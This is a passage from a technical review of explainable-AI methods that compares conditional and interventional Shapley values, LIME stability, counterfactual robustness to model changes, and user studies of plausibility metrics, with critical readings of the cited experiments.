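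- Interventional values draw the missing columns without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Papers also call conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold", and interventional values "marginal" or "off-manifold".

Suppose we explain A's score in the toy loan model, which uses education and ignores age. The five real people have an average score of 3 and A's score is 1, so the contributions of age and education must add up to −2. If only A's age is known, the interventional version combines age 1 with each real person's education. The resulting records, which include Q, have an average score of 3, the same as the real people's. The conditional version uses the education expected at age 1, which is 1.4 on the regression line from the CALIME example.

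| Known columns | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Age | 3 | 1.4 |
| Education | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for age** | **0** | **−0.8** |
| **Credit for education** | **−2** | **−1.2** |

Adding age first changes the expected score by −1.6 and adding it second changes the score by 0, so the conditional credit for age is the average, −0.8. The model does not use age, but age receives 40 per cent of the credit because it helps to predict education.

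### The case for unrealistic probes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit a column that the model ignores. In their example, two columns contain only 0 or 1, the second always copies the first, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional version credits each column with 1/4, while the interventional version gives the first 1/2 and the second 0.

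One argument for following the model distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A person's age and education may affect each other or share a cause, but the algorithm's output depends only on its inputs, and anyone can change one input without changing the others. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it by hand and let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do. This interventional calculation requires no knowledge of how the real characteristics are related.

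The copied columns also show why realistic records may not be enough to identify what a model uses. A model that returns the first column and a model that returns the second agree on every record that can occur. Only a record in which the columns differ can show which one the model uses, and every such record is unrealistic. In the toy example, Q is also an unrealistic record that helps explain the model, since its score of 5 shows that being young does not lower the output.

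### The case for realistic probes

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that models can behave erratically on records unlike their training data. The model from the first section that scores people by education but returns 0 for people like Q is an example. In the interventional explanation of A, the average score with only age known falls from 3 to 2, and age receives a credit of −0.5. That credit comes entirely from one record that may never occur. The conditional values stay the same as long as the samples used to compute them include no one like Q.

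*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that a network's behaviour on out-of-distribution records depends partly on the random seed used in training. An interventional explanation may therefore correctly describe behaviour that could have been different had the same network been trained with another seed.

Frye's group also showed how a developer could exploit this. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it by penalising its dependence on sex. The original and adjusted networks made identical predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. The interventional credit for sex fell to zero, but the conditional credit stayed similar. The interventional credit is accurate in that the adjusted network no longer responds to the sex column, but reporting it alone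 would suggest that the adjustment had removed the influence of sex. The predictions still vary with sex, presumably through related columns, and the conditional credit reflects this.

In another test, they generated 10,000 records with 20 columns. In most records all the columns agreed apart from noise, but in 1 per cent the first five ran in the opposite direction from the rest. An isolation forest identified these outliers perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it gave the most credit to the first five columns. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional error rate was far lower. Filling columns independently had created new outliers, because mixing two records breaks the agreement between columns. The test somewhat favours conditional values, since the researchers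 judged explanations by how they had generated the data, not by how the forest used the columns.

In a third result, on what conditional values measure, Frye and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten columns and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. The conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten columns closely matched these gains. Frye and colleagues also proved that for a perfectly accurate model, v(S) becomes the true probability of the outcome given the known columns, which doesn't depend on the model. This helps a researcher studying the data, but for someone checking a particular model, the explanation can miss how that model works.

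### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether an explanation should follow the model or the data depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes interventional values, which measure how the prediction would change if one forced a column to its baseline value, from conditional values, which measure how the expected prediction changes when one observes the column's value.

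Chen's group illustrated the difference with health data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index therefore had zero interventional credit, but it had some conditional credit because it is related to columns that the model does use. They suggest that conditional credit could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive column its developers left out. It could also mislead someone who wants to know which columns the model uses.

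They then tested each version on a task they thought suited it. For loans, they trained a linear model to predict default, ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them in order with the average value. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the other ranking. This result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model a column's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the column is replaced with its average. The test also changes one column and leaves related ones alone, which real applicants often cannot do.

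In a biology test, the group used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They first fitted a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the others. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Interventional values did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. As with counterfactual training, changing the model achieved much of what a more realistic explanation method was meant to do.

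If the columns are independent, conditional and interventional values are identical. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. In the toy data, one could replace education with the difference between a person's education and the level expected for their age. This new factor is uncorrelated with age, and A's credit becomes −1.6 for age and −0.4 for the new factor. Adjusting age for education instead would give −2 for education and 0 for adjusted age. Rewriting the model avoids unrealistic records, but someone still has to decide which column to adjust, and the credit depends on that choice.

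### Later compromises and tests

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) is one of several attempts at a compromise. It keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to records on the data manifold. This protects against the model's erratic behaviour off the manifold, but in the example of the copied columns it would exclude exactly the records that show which column the model uses, so the copy would again receive a credit of 1/4.

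*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits a column's credit into a part from the model and a part from the column's relationship with other columns. To illustrate with simple subtraction, age's conditional credit of −0.8 in the toy example consists of 0 from the model and −0.8 from its correlation with education. Reporting both parts would show A that the model ignores age and that age still predicts the score.

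Most current software still uses unrealistic probes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree-based models, use interventional values by default. It also provides confidence intervals for conditional importance, which existing packages lack.

It is unclear whether the choice helps people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values raised the odds of higher reported confidence by 58 per cent compared with no explanation. Filling missing columns with their averages raised those odds by 49 per cent, so realism is probably not the cause.

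The way an evaluator removes features can also decide which method scores best. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about signals such as heartbeats by removing one part at a time and generating a plausible replacement. The paper compares this approach with KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values. It scores each method by the rank correlation between the importance the method assigns to each part and the change in output when the evaluator removes that part. It calculates this score with both realistic and unrealistic replacements.

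| Data | Method | Realistic removal | Unrealistic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Synthetic signals | KernelSHAP | −0.23 | 0.49 |
| Heartbeats | GRAIL | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Heartbeats | KernelSHAP | 0.66 | 0.48 |

On synthetic signals, each method scores well under one kind of removal and negative under the other. On real heartbeats all four scores are positive, but GRAIL still leads only when the replacements are realistic. A paper that reported only one kind of removal could therefore present either method as better, depending on which kind it chose.

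Realistic removal also depends on the quality of the generator. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether held-out observations fell within their generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from perfect calibration of between 0.23 and 0.40. Calibration was poor on the same data where GRAIL's explanations scored best, so a high score under realistic removal is weak evidence that the replacements were realistic.

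## Plausibility and the stability of explanations

Some researchers expect realistic synthetic instances to make explanations more stable. Stability can mean three different things, and realism may help with one without helping with the others.

- **Across repeated runs:** the case and the model stay the same, but the method draws new random samples.
- **Across similar cases:** the model stays the same, but the method explains two people with nearly identical records.
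- **Across changed models:** the case stays the same, but a developer retrains or slightly alters the model.

Variation across repeated runs is a defect, because only the random numbers have changed. The other two kinds of variation can be legitimate. If a model treats two similar people very differently, faithful explanations for them should differ too. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) notes that some applications may need counterfactual explanations that respond to small changes.

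### The local Lipschitz estimate

A common measure of stability across similar cases divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. If e(x) is the list of coefficients that explains x, the version that Cinquini and Guidotti use is

LLE(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖e(xᵢ) − e(x)‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖, over the k nearest neighbours xᵢ

Lower values mean greater stability. The definition by Agarwal and colleagues limits the largest ratio instead of the average, so one abrupt change is enough to violate it.

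The two toy models from the first section show how unrealistic samples can affect this estimate. The first scores everyone by education, and the second differs only in giving people like Q a score of 0. Under the same assumptions as in that example, LIME gives these coefficients for age and education:

| Person | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −2.00) | (−1.13, −1.63) |
| B | (0, −0.67) | (−1.13, −0.29) |
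| C | (0, −2.00) | (0.38, −1.63) |

Under the first model, the explanations of B and C differ by 1.33 and the two people are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio for B and A is 0.60, so B's LLE over these two neighbours is 0.77. Under the second model, B's LLE rises to 1.01. The increase comes entirely from synthetic people like Q, so a realistic neighbourhood would have prevented it.

A low LLE is not always a good sign. A method that gave everyone the same explanation would score 0, and halving every coefficient would halve the score. The estimate also reflects variation between runs. If explanations from two runs on one case typically differ by 0.2, the ratio for two people who are 0.1 apart will be about 2 even if the model treats them identically.

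### Repeated runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) showed how much LIME can vary between runs. They trained a random forest on breast-cancer data with 30 columns, then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case. Each run used 1,000 synthetic samples and asked for the five most important columns. LIME selected only three columns consistently, and their order varied. LIME's current default of 5,000 samples would reduce this variation but not remove it.

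S-LIME stabilizes explanations by drawing more samples when they are needed. Lasso adds columns to the explanation one at a time. At each step, S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of samples would probably rank the two leading candidates in the same order. If the test fails, it estimates how many samples would be enough and starts again. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, so separating two closely ranked columns can take a lot of computation.

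Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between two runs as the number of columns both runs selected divided by the number either selected. Over 20 runs on a breast-cancer case, agreement on the top five columns averaged 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. The gap was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs. For two patients, LIME scored 0.26 and 0.18, while S-LIME, with up to 100,000 samples, scored 1.0 and 0.78.

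S-LIME draws its samples the same way as LIME, so they are no more realistic. Explanations can also be repeatable without many samples. If a method explained every toy case with the same 25 combinations of age and education, it would include Q every time, and its explanations would never vary between runs. Fixing LIME's random seed also makes its explanations repeatable, although a different seed might give a different explanation.

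DLIME, which uses clusters of training records, is also deterministic, but Zhou and colleagues point out that few training records may lie near the case being explained.

### Do realistic neighbourhoods help surrogates?

Cinquini and Guidotti used the LLE to compare CALIME, their causal version of LIME, with the original. They took five neighbours for each case from the 100 or so records they were explaining. LIME was at least as stable as CALIME when explanations contained up to four columns, but less stable when they contained more.

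This supports realism less strongly than the paper's claim of a significant improvement in stability suggests. One of the three datasets tested, banknote, has only four columns, so CALIME's advantage with longer explanations must come from the other two, wine-red and wdbc. The scale of the coefficients may also affect the comparison. In the paper's example of a single banknote, CALIME gave two columns much larger coefficients than LIME did, and larger coefficients tend to raise the LLE.

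Realism can also make a surrogate less stable, because realistic samples preserve correlations. When two columns rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects in a linear model. With the toy correlation of 0.8, the variance of each least-squares coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times its value with independent columns, other things being equal. LIME avoids this problem by sampling columns independently, but this produces unrealistic people like Q.

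The 2022 experiments on LINEX by Dhurandhar and colleagues help to separate the effect of realistic samples from that of the fitting procedure. LINEX fitted two resampled versions of each neighbourhood. It drops any column whose effect has opposite signs in the two versions, and otherwise uses the smaller effect.

The researchers tested LINEX and more conventional methods with three kinds of neighbourhood: random samples, samples from a generator fitted to real data, and selected real records. The table shows the average difference between a case's coefficients and those of its neighbours, so lower values are better. The generator could not handle the categorical columns in MEPS, a survey of medical spending.

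| Data | Fitting | Random samples | Generated realistic samples | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | conventional | 0.319 | 0.219 | 0.261 |
| Iris | LINEX | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| MEPS | conventional | 0.005 | not tested | 0.007 |
| MEPS | LINEX | 0.003 | not tested | 0.007 |

On the iris data, using realistic neighbourhoods instead of random samples reduced the inconsistency of conventionally fitted explanations by 18 to 31 per cent, but this difference was smaller than the standard error of LIME's score. Keeping the random samples and changing the fitting procedure reduced inconsistency by 86 per cent. On MEPS, explanations built from real records were less consistent than those built from random samples, with either fitting procedure.

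Realistic neighbourhoods did not make the coefficients' signs more consistent either. On a scale where 1 means that neighbouring explanations always agree on signs, conventional fitting on the iris data scored 0.65 with random samples, 0.63 with generated ones and 0.46 with real records.

LINEX tends to produce small coefficients, which automatically lowers the differences in the table. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with random samples LINEX also raised sign agreement on the iris data from 0.65 to 0.80, with no loss of fidelity. However, each iris explanation used only ten samples, so much of the inconsistency between neighbours may have been ordinary variation between runs.

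### Why plausible counterfactuals might survive a model change

The main practical concern with counterfactuals is whether their advice remains valid after the model changes. An applicant may spend a year following the advice, and the bank may retrain its model in that time.

Real records limit how much retrained models can disagree. Suppose the toy loan model, which approves people with an education of 5, has two possible replacements. One approves anyone whose education plus 0.2 times their age is at least 5.5. The other approves anyone whose education minus half their age is at least 2.9. All three models approve D and refuse the other four real people, but the first replacement refuses Q and the second refuses R. A model has to approve D to fit the data, but it can fit the data without approving Q or R.

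A simpler explanation is that plausible counterfactuals often lie further beyond the decision boundary. A counterfactual that only just crosses the boundary fails if the boundary moves slightly, so the extra distance makes plausible counterfactuals more stable even if their realism contributes nothing. Separating the two effects requires comparing plausible and implausible counterfactuals at the same distance from the original case, which none of the three studies below does.

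### The 2021 study of perturbed inputs

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested stability across similar cases, not across models. They were concerned about fairness because two applicants with similar finances might receive very different advice. They added random noise to each case, generated a new counterfactual and measured its distance from the original one. They did this for the closest counterfactual and for one that also had to meet a minimum density.

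The density requirement reduced the median movement for all three models on all three datasets, by 74 to 83 per cent on wine data but only 4 to 8 per cent on breast-cancer data and 9 to 14 per cent on handwritten digits.

These results look different when the movement is compared with the noise. The noise in each column had a standard deviation of 1, so its average absolute size was about 0.8. The table shows the results for softmax regression, one of the models, with all distances summed over columns.

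| Data | Columns | Average size of noise | Movement, closest | Movement, density-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 48.8 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the cases themselves, which is little sign of instability. The paper's theorem for linear classifiers has a similar implication. In data with d columns, the expected squared movement is d − 1 for the closest counterfactual and d for the case, so the counterfactual moves slightly less. Artelt and colleagues describe the growth of the counterfactual's movement with d as a "curse of dimensionality", but the noise added to the case grows with d as well.

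The wine result does show a large effect, but a density requirement can confine everyone's counterfactual to a small region, where the advice barely depends on the individual. A method that gave every applicant the same advice, to become like D, would be perfectly stable. Artelt and colleagues did not report how far the counterfactuals were from the original cases, so it is unknown whether the added stability required larger changes.

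### CONFEX and the effect of distance

*CONFEX* generates counterfactuals with conformal prediction. It accepts a candidate only if the target class is the only credible label, judging by nearby held-out data. The setting α is the permitted error rate, and the bandwidth determines how near the held-out data must be.

The paper measures sensitivity by slightly changing a case x and comparing the new counterfactual c′ with the old one, c:

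sensitivity = average of ‖c′ − c‖ / ‖c − x‖

Lower scores on the first measure are better, but its denominator is the distance from the original case, so counterfactuals farther from that case score better by construction. A second measure, called stability in the paper, perturbs the counterfactual itself. It is the average predicted probability of the target class around the counterfactual minus the standard deviation, so higher scores are better.

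The table shows results for a neural network on Californian housing data. "Ordinary" is the share of counterfactuals that LOF did not label as outliers. Sensitivity is in the paper's units.

| Method | Distance | Ordinary | Sensitivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest valid record | 0.02 | 69% | 41.83 | 0.06 |
| Wachter | 0.08 | 74% | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
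| Greedy (Schut and colleagues, adapted) | 1.71 | 1% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| CONFEX, α = 0.1, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.21 | 86% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CONFEX, α = 0.01, bandwidth 0.20 | 0.19 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| CONFEX, α = 0.01, bandwidth 0.15 | 0.47 | 58% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CONFEX, α = 0.01, bandwidth 0.10 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| CONFEX, α = 0.01, bandwidth 0.05 | 1.39 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With α at 0.1, CONFEX produced the most plausible counterfactuals of the methods compared, and its sensitivity was about 160 times lower than that of the closest valid records. But its counterfactuals were also ten times as far from the original cases, and sensitivity is divided by that distance. Multiplying each sensitivity by the average distance roughly undoes the division, and CONFEX's result is then only about 15 times lower.

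Plausibility and distance are easier to tell apart in the four rows where α is 0.01. As the bandwidth shrinks, the counterfactuals move farther from their inputs and become less plausible, yet their sensitivity keeps falling. In the last row, they are perfectly stable on both measures, and every one is an outlier. The paper suggests the method may have settled on outlying real records in this setting. The greedy method shows the same pattern, with low sensitivity and high stability, though almost all of its counterfactuals are outliers.

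The opposite also occurred for a random forest on German credit data, where all of CONFEX's counterfactuals were ordinary but their sensitivity was 0.28, against 0.09 for the closest valid records. CONFEX's sensitivity varied widely between the two repetitions, so this is weak evidence of a real disadvantage. The average distance was 2.58 for CONFEX's counterfactuals and 1.69 for the closest valid records.

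The stability measure matters to people who follow a counterfactual's advice imperfectly, for example by saving slightly less than it recommends. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) studied such setbacks on five datasets annotated with plausibility constraints. Counterfactuals were usually not robust unless the search specifically optimized for robustness, and a setback could make the advice much harder or impossible to follow.

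### ElliCE and changes to the model

Turbal and colleagues tested robustness to model changes directly. Their method, ElliCE, considers all models whose loss is within ε of the best one, known as the Rashomon set. It approximates this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's parameters θ. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a record x is

θᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

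where H describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters change. ElliCE looks for the closest record whose lowest score still reaches the approval threshold.

The subtracted term links plausibility to robustness. For a linear model with an intercept, fitted by least squares without regularisation, xᵀH⁻¹x is proportional to 1 + m², where m is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. m² is 20 for Q, 2.2 for R and 2.5 for D, so Q needs a safety margin about 2.5 times as large as that of R or D. The link is only partial, because m measures distance from the centre of all the data, not of the target class, and a typical record can still lie too close to the boundary.

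Turbal and colleagues prove that robustness and proximity trade off in linear models, where increasing ε always moves the best robust counterfactual further from the case.

The experiments tested each counterfactual against three collections of alternative models: one made by retraining with different random seeds, one by randomly perturbing the weights of a trained network (dropout), and one by altering the weights adversarially. Robustness is the share of counterfactuals that every model in the collection assigns to the target class. The table gives robustness for neural networks on a diabetes dataset and, in brackets, the counterfactuals' average distance from the original case.

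| Method | Retrained | Dropout | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 0.98 (2.15) | 0.99 (3.05) | 0.98 (3.22) |
| T:Rex | 0.94 (2.47) | 0.90 (4.18) | 0.94 (4.18) |
| ROAR | 0.86 (1.86) | 0.40 (1.86) | 0.31 (1.86) |
| PROPLACE | 0.48 (2.01) | 0.19 (2.01) | 0.08 (2.01) |

Of the four methods compared, only PROPLACE was designed to enforce plausibility, which it does by keeping counterfactuals within the range spanned by realistic samples, yet it was the least robust. Its results varied greatly between data splits, so its exact figures are uncertain. LOF was close to 1 for every method, so it could not explain the large differences in robustness.

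Robustness depends on how far a counterfactual moves in directions that increase the lowest score among the alternative models, so total distance does not fully explain the differences in robustness either. PROPLACE's counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs than ROAR's but less robust, and T:Rex's were farther than ElliCE's but slightly less robust.

Turbal and colleagues suggest that moving counterfactuals away from the boundary may push them into denser regions of the target class. If so, robustness could produce plausibility instead of the other way round. The similar LOF values do not clearly support this.

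In a comparison of methods that draw counterfactuals from the data, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals for FICO's home-loan data remained valid under every adversarially altered model, at an average distance of 5.06. None of T:Rex's did, and their average distance was 2.77. Even a real person's record can lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change to the model reverses the decision.

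## Whether the scores match human judgement

Researchers can compute distance, density and reconstruction scores without anyone looking at the records, and they often present good scores as evidence that users will find a counterfactual plausible. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that hardly anyone had checked this. Researchers had tested 25 of the methods on users, and only 7 of those against another method.

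Keane and colleagues called the usual scores "proxy" evaluations and noted that they can be circular. If a developer assumes that users find counterfactuals within the data distribution plausible, and then measures only whether the counterfactuals fall within it, the assumption remains untested.

They also gave examples of how a proxy could fail. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with 2 rooms but makes no sense. For a recording of brain activity, they compared a real recording from another class with a synthetic one that contained an abnormal spike. The real one was at a distance of 38.29 and the synthetic one at only 3.88. They expected users to find neither plausible, though this was intuition they had not tested. They recommended the local outlier factor (LOF) as a provisional way to count bad counterfactuals, and asked for experiments on whether people can recognise out-of-distribution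 records at all.

### Similarity and probability

Psychologists study counterfactuals as thoughts about how events might have gone differently. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) describe two main ways people might judge such a thought plausible.

People judge a counterfactual's plausibility partly by its similarity to what actually happened, and find it more plausible when the difference is smaller. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, trace this idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who compared the actual world with imagined worlds in which the counterfactual is true. De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, found support for it in seven studies with 6,405 people.

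The other is probability given what a person already knows. A review, *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, links the two by describing a small deviation from reality as "therefore probable". This need not hold. In the toy data, Q is more similar to A than D is, but anyone who knows that education rises with age would consider D more probable.

Proximity scores roughly match the similarity reading. Density and distance to real records match the probability reading, but they use the probability of a record in a dataset, which users may know nothing about.

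Psychologists have also suggested that people find an event plausible if they can easily imagine it. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) report in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking* that how hard it is to imagine an alternative past does not affect how plausible it seems. They say that knowledge of what does affect its plausibility is limited.

### The Alien Zoo experiment

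Kuhl and colleagues tested whether realistic counterfactuals help people learn how a model works. In an online game, players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. Growth depended on the number of leaves from plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5. Players did not know this rule and had 12 rounds to make the pack as large as possible.

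After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have produced better results. Half the players received the closest counterfactuals. The other half received counterfactuals chosen only from the model's training records, which would score perfectly on distance to real data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more.

The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who had rushed, failed attention checks or repeated the same answers. The group given the closest counterfactuals did better by the end, and the difference between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = 0.017).

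The advantage appeared late, with the paper reporting significant differences in rounds 11 and 12. The two test statistics seem to be swapped, because each fits the other round's p-value and effect size. The round 11 p-value of 0.012 also appears to be uncorrected for testing 12 rounds. Correction would raise it to about 0.14, but the difference in the final round would remain significant. Exclusions were also uneven, with 10 people removed from the closest group and 16 from the other.

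Players in the two groups rated the feedback as similarly helpful, averaging 3.70 with the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 with the training records. When asked which of the five plants mattered, players shown the closest counterfactuals classified an average of 2.85 correctly, compared with 3.21 for those shown the training records, a difference that was not significant.

The setting probably favoured the closest counterfactuals. Novices do not know what aliens normally eat, so they cannot judge whether a diet is probable. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that novices may have only similarity to rely on, and that larger changes may be harder to understand. Players could also change any plant without affecting the others, so the closest counterfactual could never recommend an impossible change, such as becoming younger.

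Players also had no reason to prefer training records, because these were no more typical of the alien world than other diets. The full dataset contained each of 32,768 diets equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a sample of 10,922 records, which could cover at most a third of those diets. The experiment shows that restricting counterfactuals to a sample can make them less useful, but it is weak evidence about data in which some combinations are rare.

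### Counterfactuals made by people

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactuals and compared these with machine-made ones. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The students saw the network's answer and the correct one, then edited each image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers asked half the students to make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot, five students did the same task with 30 quick sketches of objects.

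Four methods produced counterfactuals for the same images: the Wachter search, the prototype method, REVISE and CEM, which uses an autoencoder to keep images realistic. The students, even those asked to make minimal changes, changed the digits much more than every method except REVISE did.

The table shows some of the scores used to measure how well the edited digits represented their class. "Confidence" is the network's average confidence when some of its units are randomly switched off. "Substitutability" is the accuracy on real digits of a classifier trained only on the edited images, as a percentage of the accuracy achieved with selected real examples.

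| Source | Confidence (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF score (higher is better) | Substitutability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Prototype | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |

Human-made images led clearly on confidence but only narrowly on IM1 and substitutability. They came third on LOF, behind REVISE and the prototype method, and third on the sketches too. If human-made images are the standard, LOF ranks the methods poorly here, since it puts REVISE far ahead of them.

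Delaney and colleagues also measured prototypicality, which is how similar an image is to the most representative real images of the correct class. They counted two images as similar if training on either would adjust the network in much the same direction. The human-made images were the most prototypical on both datasets. For example, when the network mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods changed a few pixels or failed to produce an image.

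These results partly reflect the task. The students were correcting a mistake, so they had to turn a poorly written 5 into a clearer 5, whereas a counterfactual more often turns a good example of one class into an example of another. The researchers also averaged all the students' versions of each image before scoring them, which may have made the result look more typical than the individual versions. They conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to prototypes, but the students made images and did not choose between explanations.

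The students' large edits seem to conflict with the Alien Zoo result, where small changes worked better. But the students knew what a 5 or a helicopter looks like, while the Alien Zoo players knew nothing about alien diets. Alien Zoo also tested learning, whereas the student experiment recorded the edits people produced.

### Comparing seven metrics with ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested whether a better score goes with a better rating, which neither of the other two experiments did. They used the prototype method to explain predictions about whether mushrooms are edible, how obese people are and whether patients have heart disease. They selected 85 of the valid counterfactuals, with 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease.

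The 167 participants each saw 12 counterfactuals next to the original records, with the changes highlighted. They rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a combined quality score.

They compared the ratings with seven automated metrics.

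| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | number of features changed |
| Proximity | total change from the original |
| Closeness | average distance to the five nearest training records |
| Diversity | how unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | product of two classifiers' probabilities for the target class |
| Trust score | distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
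| Completeness | share of the importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed ones |

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed the trust score to judge whether a classifier's prediction is reliable. For a record z, it is

trust(z) = d(z, nearest other class) / d(z, predicted class)

Liedeker's group used the average distance to the three nearest records in each class. They first removed the records in the sparsest parts of each class so that outliers would not distort the result.

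A high trust score does not mean a record is realistic. Suppose that A, B and C were refused a loan, D and E were approved, and a model approves both Q and R. If the score uses only the nearest record in each class, with no filtering, R scores 3.61 because it is much closer to the approved people. Q scores 0.75 because it is closer to B, who was refused. If the model also approved a person with age 50 and education 50, that record would score 1.04, higher than Q, because its distances to the nearest approved and refused people are both huge and almost equal. Jiang and colleagues also found that the score worked less well with many features.

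Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score was significantly correlated with combined quality (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). It accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in quality. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

On the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with ratings of sufficiency of detail, satisfaction and combined quality, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.64. On the heart disease dataset, no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

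The paper highlights correlations with the plausibility rating only for the obesity data. There, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings, including plausibility, at between 0.37 and 0.52. Closeness, the most direct measure of distance from real data, is not among the highlighted scores. With 30 counterfactuals, a correlation of 0.37 is barely significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.64.

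### Which direction is better?

The signs of these correlations are uncertain. The questionnaire used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number meant a better rating. The paper does not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations.

Its table of average ratings appears to use the original scale, on which lower ratings are better. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, and perceived accuracy the highest, at 2.20. On that scale, participants found the explanations fairly easy to understand. If the table used a reversed scale, understandability would instead be the worst-rated quality.

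However, the researchers interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings. On the original scale, where lower numbers are better, the same correlations would mean that people preferred more and larger changes and rated counterfactuals with higher trust scores as worse. The researchers may have reversed the ratings for the correlations but not for the table. Unless the data or code confirm this, the study supports a modest association between the trust score and quality but not its direction.

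### Why the correlations may be weak

Combining the metrics did little to improve predictions of human ratings. Liedeker's group tried all 127 possible combinations with several prediction models and measured R² on unseen counterfactuals. An R² below 0 means that a model did worse than always predicting the average rating. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best type of model. The paper looks most closely at predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. There, the best random forest reached an R² of 0.33 with three metrics, but adding more made the predictions worse.

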